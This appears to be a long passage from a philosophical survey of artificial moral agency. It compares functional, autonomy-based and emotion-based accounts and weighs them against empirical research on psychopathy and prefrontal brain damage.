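The most common objection to Floridi and Sanders is that some things that meet their criteria are obviously not moral agents. Some of Floridi's own examples support this objection. In one, a commercial computer game uses something like Menace as the opponent. If the program still loses after enough practice, he says, it "behaves unethically", because it deprives players of a real challenge and might hurt sales. He admits the example takes "a little contrivance". Even so, a game that is too easy is a disappointing product, and it seems wrong to accuse it of misconduct.

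One response keeps the functional approach but requires more functions. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give the three criteria an explicitly ethical meaning. On their reading, an artificial moral agent takes in information about its environment, makes ethical judgements on its own, and acts on them in complex and novel situations without a human guiding it at the time. This excludes Menace and the email filter, because neither makes ethical judgements.

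The emotion search agent comes closer to meeting this version than the original. It derives ethical verdicts, and Formosa and Ryan allow that a program that only gives advice can be an artificial moral agent. But it handles novel situations badly, because it needs bloggers to have already written about them.

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), John Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent, even if it isn't a person, if it meets three conditions: it is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, we can make sense of its behaviour only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm, and it behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

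Sullins departs most from Floridi and Sanders in his question about responsibility. A hospital robot that dispenses the right pills could satisfy their criteria. Sullins would also look for behaviour that makes sense only if the robot understands that it has a duty to the patient, such as refusing to leave for a less urgent task until someone has taken over. The emotion search agent fails this test, and also the one for intention, because counting words explains everything it does.

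Sullins compares robots with dogs, but Balogh (2019) questions the analogy in *Probing Networked Agency*. One reason to doubt it is that training directs a dog's existing desires for food, play and company, whereas a robot's makers have to supply its goals as well.

### Moral agency as a matter of degree

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place systems on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts, so they don't have to draw a sharp line between moral agents and other systems. An autopilot, for example, has a lot of autonomy and little sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethics has more sensitivity but hardly any autonomy.

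They use *operational morality* for the low end of both scales, where designers have foreseen the situations that will arise and built in the right responses. *Functional morality* begins when the system itself can assess a moral problem and respond to it. It comes in degrees, and a system can have much of it without being a full moral agent.

This describes the emotion search agent better than a yes-or-no answer does. The agent has little autonomy and is sensitive to one morally relevant fact, which is how people write about an act. It can detect that people condemn theft, but it would not detect a theft taking place.

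The drawback is that some decisions are yes or no. A hospital can give a program more or less freedom, but it has to decide whether to let the program withdraw treatment without asking a doctor. Knowing that the program has moderate functional morality settles this only if someone also decides how much is enough.

Howard and Muntean, in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), are more ambitious and propose a model of an artificial *autonomous* moral agent. Their agent finds moral patterns in data on how people behave and learns to use them to classify that behaviour. They reject building moral agents on rules and instead combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with evolutionary computation, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate programs and keeps the better ones.

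Howard and Muntean call the underlying theory "moral dispositional functionalism". A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as an honest person tends to return lost wallets. Most researchers in machine ethics focus on whether a particular action is right, but Howard and Muntean want the machine to develop stable tendencies of its own, as people do when they acquire virtues. Their worked example is based on Garrett Hardin's metaphor of a lifeboat with limited room, whose passengers must decide whether to let more people on board.

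Howard and Muntean's agent and the Hokkaido programs both get their morality from data about people. The Hokkaido decision rule stays fixed, but learning changes how Howard and Muntean's agent classifies new cases, so the agent has a much better claim to adaptability. It is less clear whether its judgements are its own, since it learned its patterns from other people's behaviour. Howard and Muntean could reply that children also learn virtue by watching others, though a child can later decide that the adults were wrong.

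### Judging by appearances

In *Moral Appearances* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that robots lack consciousness and feelings, and that robots that only followed rules might be dangerous in the way psychopaths are. But he thinks future robots could learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He finds this less troubling than it sounds because we can't observe other people's feelings either, so human morality also relies on appearances.

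He describes such robots as "quasi-moral". His claim is weaker than Floridi and Sanders's, because they say that some machines are moral agents, while he says only that machines might take part in our moral life by seeming to be. But he also requires a quasi-moral robot to be convincing, whereas Floridi's email filter does not have to appear upset when it deletes an important message. A language model that responds gently to news of a death might meet this requirement, but the emotion search agent would not, because it only outputs a word such as "bad".

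Coeckelbergh is right that we depend on appearances, but we also treat them as evidence of something else. Suppose a man treats an elderly neighbour kindly for years, and she then discovers that he was after her savings. She will probably conclude that he was never really kind, even though his behaviour was perfect. If appearances were all that mattered, she should conclude that he was kind until she found out.

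This suggests that people care about more than how an agent appears. It doesn't show that the missing element is feeling, because the man lacked concern for his neighbour, and Véliz and Semler disagree about whether concern requires feeling.

### Has the subject changed?

Adding functions helps with the complaint that the criteria admit too much, but not with Himma's objection that accountability, in the ordinary sense that involves praise and censure, is central to the meaning of "moral agency". If he is right, Floridi and Sanders have answered a different question from the one people were asking. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticizes them on related grounds, for essentially treating moral agents as systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction.

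Floridi could point out that the concept has changed before. Many people now accept that a company can be directly accountable for polluting a river, although a company has no mind of its own. He thinks this extension doesn't go far enough, because it treats companies as groups of humans. Extending the concept again might be worthwhile if it helped us find and correct the sources of harm.

But we can get most of these benefits without the extension. Brey (2014) calls the components of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", and offers this as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. An email filter that loses a job offer is a moral factor. We can identify it, study its effects and replace it without saying that it did anything wrong. Brey thinks advanced robots may one day be capable of moral deliberation that makes them resemble human moral agents, but will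 probably still lack important features of full human agency.

Himma's objection therefore seems right about Floridi and Sanders's concept. Their concept is useful for tracing harm, but it leaves out what makes the question about machines interesting, which is whether they could do wrong in the sense that people do. The objection is weaker against Sullins, who requires behaviour that shows an understanding of responsibility. To reject his version, Himma has to argue that such behaviour is not enough without consciousness, rather than just appeal to what the word means.

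Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has become confused and has little practical use, so they would rather ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency.

The answer could vary between practices. A hospital might let a program advise staff about a patient who refuses treatment, because doctors can check the advice. It might not let the program obtain the patient's consent to an operation, and it would be odd to let the program apologise to the family if the operation went wrong. The hospital can make these decisions without first deciding whether the program is a moral agent, and supporters of Floridi and Véliz could accept the same arrangement.

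They might still disagree about why the program should not apologise. If the reason is that families would find it offensive, the hospital could change its policy once families got used to the idea. But some might object that an apology means something only when it comes from someone who regrets what happened. In that case no change in people's attitudes would be enough, and the hospital would need to know whether a program can regret anything. Behdadi and Munthe's approach lets people postpone that question for many practices, but probably not for this one.

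## The view that autonomy and moral reasons matter more than feeling

An apology has to come from whoever made the mistake. A receptionist who reads out a surgeon's letter of apology may feel terrible about the operation, but she hasn't apologised for it, because she didn't perform it. A hospital program that recommended the wrong operation might be in a similar position, even if it could feel regret. If people chose all its goals and the reasons it weighed, the mistake was arguably theirs.

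Some philosophers therefore think the main things current machines lack are goals and reasons of their own. They treat consciousness as a separate question, and several think a moral agent could do without it. They require more of a machine than Floridi and Sanders do, but unlike Véliz, they don't require it to feel anything.

### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

Formosa and colleagues distinguish three levels of agency. Their example of basic agency is a bacterium, which moves towards nutrients and away from harmful substances. It does this without conscious awareness, but its goal is to survive, and it continually adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings to do so. They use Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but read them more strictly, so that an agent must also pursue its own aims.

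Autonomous agency requires much more. On the account that Formosa and colleagues adopt, an autonomous agent's values must be its own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. It also needs certain skills and attitudes, such as self-respect and the ability to reflect critically. It must be able to do three things:

- *Set its own goals.* The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this involves wanting to have the desires one acts on. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes fails this test when he lights one.
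- *Make genuine choices.* Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but hardly directs his own life.
- *Question its values and change them.*

Moral agency adds that moral requirements can and should guide what the agent does, and that others can hold it responsible for meeting them.

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems fail even at the basic level, because people specify in advance what a system will optimise and the system has no body with which to explore and learn from its surroundings. They describe language models as reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts.

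That description is partly out of date. Current language-model agents can use tools such as a web browser, try another approach when one fails, and keep notes for next time.

The argument about goals is stronger, but it isn't enough that a machine's goals came from someone or something else, since the bacterium didn't choose survival either. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, whereas a machine's goals serve its users. But a honeybee that stings an intruder dies defending the hive, and it would be odd to deny that the bee is an agent.

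### A limited moral agency

Formosa and colleagues allow that future machines could be moral agents of a limited kind without being conscious. They give the example of a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Even this toaster can do too little to qualify, since it can only make toast and switch a light on or off. But a system that could identify moral considerations in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, weigh them and decide might qualify. They think the most promising design is a hybrid that learns from examples, guided by ethical principles.

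They explore this possibility without arguing that it is real, and admit that what looks like moral deliberation might be sophisticated pattern matching. If such a machine existed, they think it would be a moral agent but not a moral patient, so nobody could wrong it, because they believe moral patients must be conscious. Floridi and Sanders had dismissed that combination as "utterly unrealistic".

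Their position contains a tension, because they say that questioning one's values takes a degree of self-consciousness. If self-consciousness involves experience, a machine without experience could never be fully autonomous, which would limit its moral agency. If self-consciousness only requires that the machine can represent itself and its values, the lack of experience is no obstacle. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being could be autonomous without having a life that goes well or badly for it, but he also points to plausible views on which autonomy entails consciousness. Someone who prefers to talk about autonomy may therefore still have to ask whether the machine is conscious.

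### Judging well on other people's authority

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and must also be autonomous, since otherwise it can't be responsible for what it does. He thinks artificial agents normally fail because they can't meet both conditions at once.

Gudmunsen's main example is an imaginary "Moral Decision Machine", which has a database of human moral decisions and applies them discerningly to new situations. If the people in the database generally treated a patient's fear as a reason to talk to the patient again before accepting a refusal, the machine would too, but it would stop doing so if the fear turned out to be well founded. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons just as people do.

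But the Moral Decision Machine always relies on moral deference, which means taking a moral belief from someone else. Most of us defer to a mechanic about our brakes, but it seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so, even if the friend is right. One explanation is that people who defer about morality give up some of their autonomy. Sparrow's Adam did this once, when he let an app decide about his father's treatment. Because the machine defers in every decision, Gudmunsen concludes that it is not responsible for what it decides.

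This fits the emotion search agent well, since it consults bloggers about every phrase, but it fits a trained language model less well, since the model doesn't look up its training examples when it answers. Similarly, a woman whose grandmother taught her that interrupting is rude doesn't defer to her grandmother each time she waits for someone to finish, because she now sees for herself that interrupting is rude. If the model's judgements still aren't its own, the problem must be how it came to have them.

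### Can designed values be a system's own?

Suppose a neuroscientist secretly rewires Ann's brain overnight so that she cares about his charity more than anything else. In the morning she reflects carefully and gives it her savings. Many people would say that the decision to give wasn't really hers, although nothing is wrong with how she reasons now. Philosophers use manipulation cases like this to argue that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. The objection from design extends this argument to machines, claiming that a designed system's values can never be its own because somebody put them there.

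One reply is that parents train children too, and if this made the children's values someone else's, no adult would have any of their own. This answers the simplest version of the objection, since a value can be someone's own even if it came from outside.

However, developers have more control over a model than parents have over a child. A mother who wants an honest son can't choose his temperament or his friends, and he may rebel. Developers can choose what a model learns from, test the result and retrain the model if they dislike it. Models still often behave in ways nobody intended, but a developer's mistake doesn't make the resulting behaviour the model's own choice.

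Most parents hope their children will eventually judge for themselves, so they put up with some criticism, whereas companies mostly want a product to keep to its intended purpose.

Formosa and colleagues compare current systems to people raised under strongly oppressive socialisation, because training imposes the systems' "values", often including human biases, and the systems can't critically revise them. But a woman brought up to think her opinions don't matter is still a moral agent, who can keep or break a promise. If language models were like her, they would have some autonomy, though too little.

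A more important difference may be that she wanted food and company, and disliked being hurt, before anyone taught her what to value. These wants can conflict with what she was taught and give her a reason to question it. A language model has no obvious equivalent. It has learned from people who disagree about almost everything, so it has many criticisms to draw on, but it is unclear whether this gives it a standpoint of its own.

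In *AI and the Sense of Self*, Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022) try to build such a standpoint. They complain that engineers impose ethics on machines through rewards and constraints, and propose that an agent should instead count other people's gains as partly its own. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 10. The betrayed player is assumed here to get 0.

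An agent in their model multiplies the other player's payoff by a number γ between 0 and 1, adds its own payoff, and divides the total by 1 + γ. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 10/(1 + γ), so cooperating is better if γ is above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 10γ/(1 + γ) and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if γ is above 1/9. An agent with γ set to 0.8 therefore always cooperates, without any outside reward or threat.

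But if a programmer changed the 0.8 to 0.5, the agent would betray anyone who cooperated, and nothing in the model would give it a reason to object. Its concern for others is part of how it works, yet it has no more say over that concern than Ann had over hers.

### Evolving a moral agent

Gudmunsen thinks design doesn't always rule out autonomy. He holds that an agent's history supports its autonomy if the causal source of its actions is not another agent. A designer is often the source of a machine's actions, whereas a mother is usually not the source of her grown son's. A designed agent could meet the condition if its actions came from something that isn't an agent, such as randomness or evolution.

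Gudmunsen prefers evolution, and looks to artificial life, where researchers let populations of simple digital organisms evolve. He divides the human response to moral reasons into biological, psychological and conceptual capacities. The first two are fairly common in nature. Even bees respond to some moral reasons in his sense, though not adequately. The conceptual capacities, which would include the ability to see an act as unfair, have evolved only in humans. He expects artificial organisms to acquire biological capacities easily, psychological ones with difficulty, and conceptual ones with even more difficulty. He suggests that researchers might have to supply some conceptual capacities by other means, but acknowledges that this could undermine the organisms' autonomy.

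This problem seems to affect the whole project. Researchers who let only generous organisms reproduce would be breeding for generosity, as dog breeders do for gentleness, and could easily count as its source. If they interfere less, the organisms' values are more plausibly their own, but there is less reason to expect those values to be good, since evolution also produced cuckoos that leave their young for other birds to raise. Gudmunsen might accept some unfamiliar values, because he wants artificial moral agents partly for a non-human perspective that could expose human biases.

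His condition also implies that two identical programs could differ in moral agency because one evolved and an engineer wrote the other. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ and asks whether it would matter if TJ turned out to come from procreation, a laboratory or a magician. If TJ had spent years making promises and keeping most of them, it would be strange to stop holding TJ responsible after learning that a laboratory made TJ. But we might well reconsider if we found that the laboratory had planned each promise. TJ's responsibility seems to depend on how closely someone else controlled TJ's conduct, and evolution is only one way to loosen that control.

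### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons even if the weapons made moral decisions as good as ours, because machines can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but can't care about the reasons behind them. They would object to an armed machine that had evolved as much as to one that was designed. They allow that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh their objection. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound.

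The comparison with the soldier is less helpful than it seems. He worries us partly because of what he might do when nobody is watching, but the argument assumes that the weapon decides as well as a good soldier would. If we set that worry aside, some unease remains, but it's harder to tell whether we object to his reasons for killing or just to the army having someone like him in its ranks.

The argument also depends on what acting for a reason is. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis distinguishes reasons that explain what someone does from reasons for which they do it. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping explains your absence, but it wasn't your reason for staying away. If you see a doctor because you keep oversleeping, it is your reason for going. As in the first case, a count of angry words explains why the emotion search agent outputs "bad" for theft, but the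 program doesn't treat anger or anything else as a reason against stealing.

### Beliefs and desires

On the standard philosophical account, people act for a reason when the right beliefs and desires cause what they do. Semler gives the example of an agent that picks up the phone because it wants to chat and believes a friend is calling. If it had no such desire or belief, and nothing that did the same job, lifting the phone would just be a movement. So acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires in some sense.

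Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that machines can have the necessary attitudes. Semler lists three popular accounts of belief, which treat it as an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour that makes sense if we attribute the belief, or a state with the right causes and effects. None of these requires experience. For instance, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing this doesn't feel like anything.

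Semler and Gudmunsen agree that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, but they disagree about whether today's machines have beliefs. In her thesis, Semler argues that current language models and systems trained by trial and error have no mental states, whether we look at their behaviour or their internal representations. Gudmunsen thinks many artificial agents already have beliefs and desires in the functional sense. It is hard to credit a model with a belief about lying if its answers condemn a lie to a patient but approve of the same lie when someone rephrases the question. People are inconsistent too, so whether a model has beliefs depends largely on how stable its answers are.

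### Experience

Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks would injure a bystander by taking the short path home. He has to notice the bystander, treat the possible injury as a reason against that path, and take the longer one because of it. He would have taken the short path if nobody had been there. Semler argues that an agent could do all of this without feeling anything.

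Semler also answers the worry that only feelings can move anyone to act. Most philosophers reject the view that people always act to get pleasant feelings or avoid unpleasant ones, which implies that everyone who helps a stranger is pursuing their own comfort. But Véliz's argument doesn't depend on this view. When a father runs into a burning house to save his child, his fear for the child may be a large part of what it is for him to care, even though he isn't looking for a pleasant feeling. Semler admits her position is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without being conscious.

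Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because we competently judge which non-human beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. This inference seems hasty. We can rule out bees without knowing whether they are conscious because they fail on other grounds, such as not understanding what a promise is. The argument would be stronger with an example of a non-human that we confidently count as a moral agent while doubting that it feels anything.

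Companies are perhaps the best candidates for moral agents without feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) points out that groups and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might be responsible moral agents under certain conditions.

But as Gudmunsen notes, groups respond to moral reasons because they consist of people, and machines have no human members. Companies therefore show that an agent can be responsible without feelings of its own, but not that it could be responsible if nobody involved felt anything.

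List also thinks there might be a case for giving AI systems a stronger moral status if they were ever conscious, although he considers this very hypothetical for now. Semler argues in her thesis that artificial moral agents without consciousness would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community. One can imagine a hospital trusting such an agent to allocate beds but not to sit with a dying patient.

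### What a system would need

The arguments suggest that a machine would need five things to be a moral agent on this view. The table shows how these apply to the emotion search agent, Pontier and Hoorn's medical reasoner as built, and a typical current language-model agent.

| Condition | Emotion search agent | Duty-based reasoner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting goals | No. It stops after each query. | Doubtful. Its duties are fixed, but it pursues nothing between cases. | Partly. It can pursue a task over many steps, but someone else usually sets the task. |
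| Memory of its own acts | No. It treats each phrase separately. | No. It treats each case separately. | Partly. It can consult a record if its software keeps one. |
| Power to act | No. It outputs a word. | No. It recommends an option to a person. | Yes, within the tools and permissions it has. |
| Ability to question its objective | No. | No. When the weights failed, its makers added a rule. | Doubtful. It can criticise or refuse an instruction, but not normally change its training. |
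| Grasp of moral reasons | No. It counts words that people wrote in response to such reasons. | A little. It weighs duties, but a person rates the options. | Disputed. It can apply reasons to new cases, but may only be imitating how people do so. |

Some of these marks could easily change. The Hokkaido group's planned "conscience" would give the emotion search agent a memory of its actions, and the medical reasoner would gain some ability to act if it became part of a companion robot. Neither change would help either system question its objective.

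A written record may be enough memory for a language-model agent to keep a promise, if the agent treats the promise as its own. After all, a man with amnesia who reads in his diary that he promised to visit his sister, and then goes, seems to have kept his promise.

The ability to question an objective is harder to assess. When asked, a language model can give several good objections to always trying to be helpful, and then carry on being helpful. Many people also criticise their jobs and keep doing them, but some resign. A model may refuse a task, as with the misleading college advert, but its developers may have trained it to do so.

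Semler's thesis distinguishes whether an agent can act wrongly from whether it can be responsible, which may help with systems that meet only some of the conditions for moral agency. A language-model agent that deletes a family's photographs to free up space might, in principle, act wrongly without deserving blame. Semler thinks existing systems have neither kind of moral agency, but a future system could become capable of acting wrongly before it could be responsible.

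## Does moral judgement need felt emotion?

The first disagreement between Véliz, Semler, and Floridi and Sanders is about whether a moral judge must feel something or can simply know what others feel. A language-model agent that deletes a family's photographs can usually predict that the family will be upset. Véliz thinks this is not enough, because a being that feels nothing cannot understand why that matters. Semler thinks it could be enough, and Floridi and Sanders do not require even that prediction.

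Feeling could matter to moral judgement at different times. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel nothing about a patient and still know that she shouldn't leave him in pain. She doesn't need to feel anything at that moment, but she may have needed the feelings she had on other days to learn what is bad about pain. She might also be able to judge correctly without any feeling but not be motivated to help him.

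### Hume, Smith and Kant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume says sympathy begins when we notice the outward signs of someone's feeling, such as a groan, and form an idea of the feeling. The idea then becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume thought moral approval and disapproval were feelings too, which arise when we sympathise with the people an act affects and set aside our own interests. An emotion detector can label the groan "pain", but this is equivalent only to forming the idea, so on Hume's account the detector does not yet feel the disapproval that moral judgement requires.

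Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought sympathy depends more on imagining ourselves in someone's situation than on seeing their emotion. We can blush for a rude guest who isn't embarrassed. A perfect emotion detector would miss that the guest ought to be embarrassed, because there is no embarrassment to detect. A language model does better because it can infer this from a description of the guest's behaviour, but Smith's observer also feels embarrassed.

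Immanuel Kant bases morality on reason. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he imagines a man whose own troubles have left him unmoved by other people's, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thinks this help has a moral worth that the man's earlier help, given out of sympathy, lacked. Sympathy can also mislead. In an example by the philosopher Barbara Herman, someone sees a man struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and kindly helps him carry it, though the man is a thief. A robot that responded to signs of strain would help him too.

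Kant therefore seems to give partial support to the idea that a machine could make moral judgements without felt emotion. He thought that recognising a duty produces a special feeling of respect in human beings, and that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. He did not think a purely rational being without human senses would need such a feeling. A machine might be such a being, but it would also need a free and rational will, which a list of detected emotions does not provide.

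### Telling moral rules from other rules

Psychologists have studied moral judgement in people whose emotions are impaired. One common test measures whether people distinguish breaking a convention, such as by talking in class, from doing something morally wrong, such as hitting a classmate. Most people would say that talking was fine if the teacher allowed it, but would still object to hitting. *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) reports that children draw this distinction from the age of 39 months.

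They also describe an experiment in which participants heard that someone had "done dool", an invented phrase. Participants treated the act as a moral matter if it made another person cry, but as a matter of convention if the teacher told the person who did it off instead. The Hokkaido programs cannot separate the two cases, since words for tears and words for reprimands both push the verdict towards "bad".

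In 1995 James Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and guilt. The other patients drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths largely did not. Blair suggested that most children find other people's distress unpleasant, and come to find the thought of causing it unpleasant too. He proposed that psychopaths never make this connection, so they see hitting someone as just another way of breaking the rules.

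However, the psychopaths said that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. This was odd, because if they thought all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that even hitting was fine with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed to get out sooner. But as Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, the same answers could mean that psychopaths see every rule as a moral one.

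Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, removed the incentive to look good by telling 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, then asking which half. This time the prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

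Levy objects that the prisoner study asked a different question from Blair's. Blair asked the patients what they themselves thought, whereas the prisoners could succeed by predicting what most people would say. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning any of them. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and that prisoners with greater emotional deficits on the psychopathy checklist did perform worse on the task.

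Levy's objection seems right, and it applies equally to programs. Delphi and the emotion search agent predict other people's verdicts, as Levy thinks the prisoners did. Aharoni and colleagues' result therefore shows that someone with blunted emotions can learn where most people draw the line, but it doesn't show whether that person agrees with them.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American online workers judged whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others judged whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both judgements, so neither a lack of knowledge of society's norms nor a lack of agreement with them alone fully explains the differences.

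### Dilemmas and damaged brains

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) used dilemmas instead of rules to compare 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths, which suggests that their emotional responses were weaker.

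All the men answered 21 dilemmas. Seven were impersonal, such as whether to divert the runaway trolley, and 14 were personal, such as whether to push the stranger into its path. Every group was more willing to cause harm in the impersonal cases, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Cima and colleagues conclude that normal social emotions are not necessary for this kind of judgement.

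But with only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes more often on average, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Another problem is that the question, "Would you" do it, is about what someone would choose rather than what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that these traits can change people's choices without changing their judgments of what is right.

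Other studies of how psychopaths respond to moral dilemmas have conflicting results. *Rational, emotional, or both* plausibly attributes this to different components of psychopathy, which pull people's answers in opposite directions, so the result depends on who is in the sample. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that trolley dilemmas are the wrong test because they test abstract principles rather than whether someone sees what is wrong with frightening people.

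Brain injuries provide clearer evidence because they can impair emotion while leaving intelligence largely intact. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. All six had weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures and little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The researchers compared their responses to 50 scenarios with those of 12 people who had other brain damage and 12 who had none.

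The patients answered normally when a scenario was not about morality or when the harm was impersonal. They also agreed with everyone else that you should not abandon your baby just because caring for it is a burden. They differed in the 13 scenarios that set a horrible act against a larger benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would approve of the act were about five times those in either comparison group. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six patients, but they were more likely to approve in all 13 scenarios.

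Koenigs and colleagues think the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as "don't hurt people" and "save as many as you can". The patients gave the usual answer when only one rule applied. When the rules conflicted, most people decided based on their horror at the act, which the patients felt less strongly.

Two further findings fit this explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to such dilemmas are less willing to cause harm for the greater good. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse of the prefrontal pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region best known for its role in memory. These patients reacted more emotionally than other people and were less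 willing to sacrifice one person for several.

But the patients had not simply lost their emotions. In the ultimatum game, where a player can accept a share of some money or leave both players with nothing, people with the same kind of damage angrily rejected unfair offers more often than others did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* cites this as a reason to doubt simple explanations based on reduced emotion. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage blunts concern for others but also weakens control over anger. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* adds that such patients tend to judge acts by their results and overlook intentions, which is not obviously an emotional problem.

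Cima and colleagues suggest that emotion might determine how bad an act seems, while some other process produces the judgement that it is bad. On this view, a person without the emotion would still judge smothering a baby to be bad, but would be more easily persuaded that the benefit outweighed the harm.

The patients' abnormal judgements may still be correct. A utilitarian would say that the patients got the hard cases right because horror did not distract them.

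### Judging and being moved to act

The evidence indicates that people with seriously impaired social emotions still get most moral questions right, at least by other people's standards. Their judgements differ from other people's mainly when familiar rules conflict. This counts against the view that each moral judgement requires a feeling at the time.

It is much weaker evidence against Véliz. The patients with prefrontal damage were injured as adults, so they could have learned what cruelty is while their emotions still worked. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people who had similar damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike patients injured as adults, they grew up with poor moral reasoning as well as poor behaviour. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that emotion may matter more for learning morality than for applying it later.

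Everyone in these studies felt something. Psychopaths get angry and bored, and they dislike being hurt. A machine may never have had an experience of any kind, and no human experiment has tested moral judgement in such a subject.

Evidence about motivation, by contrast, suggests that emotion matters for acting on moral judgements. Many patients with prefrontal damage can explain what they should do in a social situation but then do something else. Psychopaths also commit serious crimes that they can correctly describe as wrong. A natural conclusion is that they know but don't care, as Cima and colleagues' title puts it.

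But their experiment measured answers to dilemmas, not caring, and the psychopaths' indifference was already part of their diagnosis. The 23 other offenders gave the same answers and had normal stress reactions, yet they had also committed crimes such as murder and sexual assault. Psychopaths tend to be impulsive as well as unfeeling, so poor self-control could explain some of what they do. The evidence makes it likely that feeling helps people act on their moral knowledge, but it doesn't show that only feeling could do this.

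A machine might not need feeling for this purpose. Software can connect a verdict directly to an action, so that a robot that classifies a shove as wrong does not shove, whether or not it cares. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether this counts as being moved by a moral reason, and no study of patients can settle that question.

### Robots with emotion-like states

Some researchers want to give machines something that functions like emotion. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues propose robots that learn right and wrong from experience instead of following rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The robots would have simulated hormones and internal variables that they must keep within limits, so that some things would be good or bad for the robots themselves.

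Their basic model has four emotions. Hope is expecting something good, and fear is expecting something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief follows when the bad thing doesn't happen. The robot adds hope and relief and subtracts fear and frustration to work out how good or bad its state is overall. Shame and pride are social versions of fear and hope. A robot is ashamed, in this sense, when it expects scorn or blame, and proud when it expects praise.

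Suppose a robot has the goal of getting a toy that a child is holding. It predicts some benefit from taking the toy, which gives it a hope value of 0.4, and predicts that the child's mother will scold it, which gives it a shame value of 0.7. (The numbers are illustrative.) Subtracting shame from hope gives -0.3, so the robot leaves the toy alone. An emotion detector could report that the mother looked cross, but the report would not change what the detector did next.

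The robot would learn much of this by watching others. If it saw one person hit another and heard a cry, it should work out who caused the harm and enter a state, such as anger or compassion, that makes it protest or step in. Identifying who caused the harm is essential. The philosopher Shaun Nichols criticised Blair's account of how children learn morality because floods also cause distress, and nobody thinks a flood has done wrong. A robot that merely linked events with crying would treat the flood as a wrongdoer. Balkenius and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring the robot to understand responsibility.

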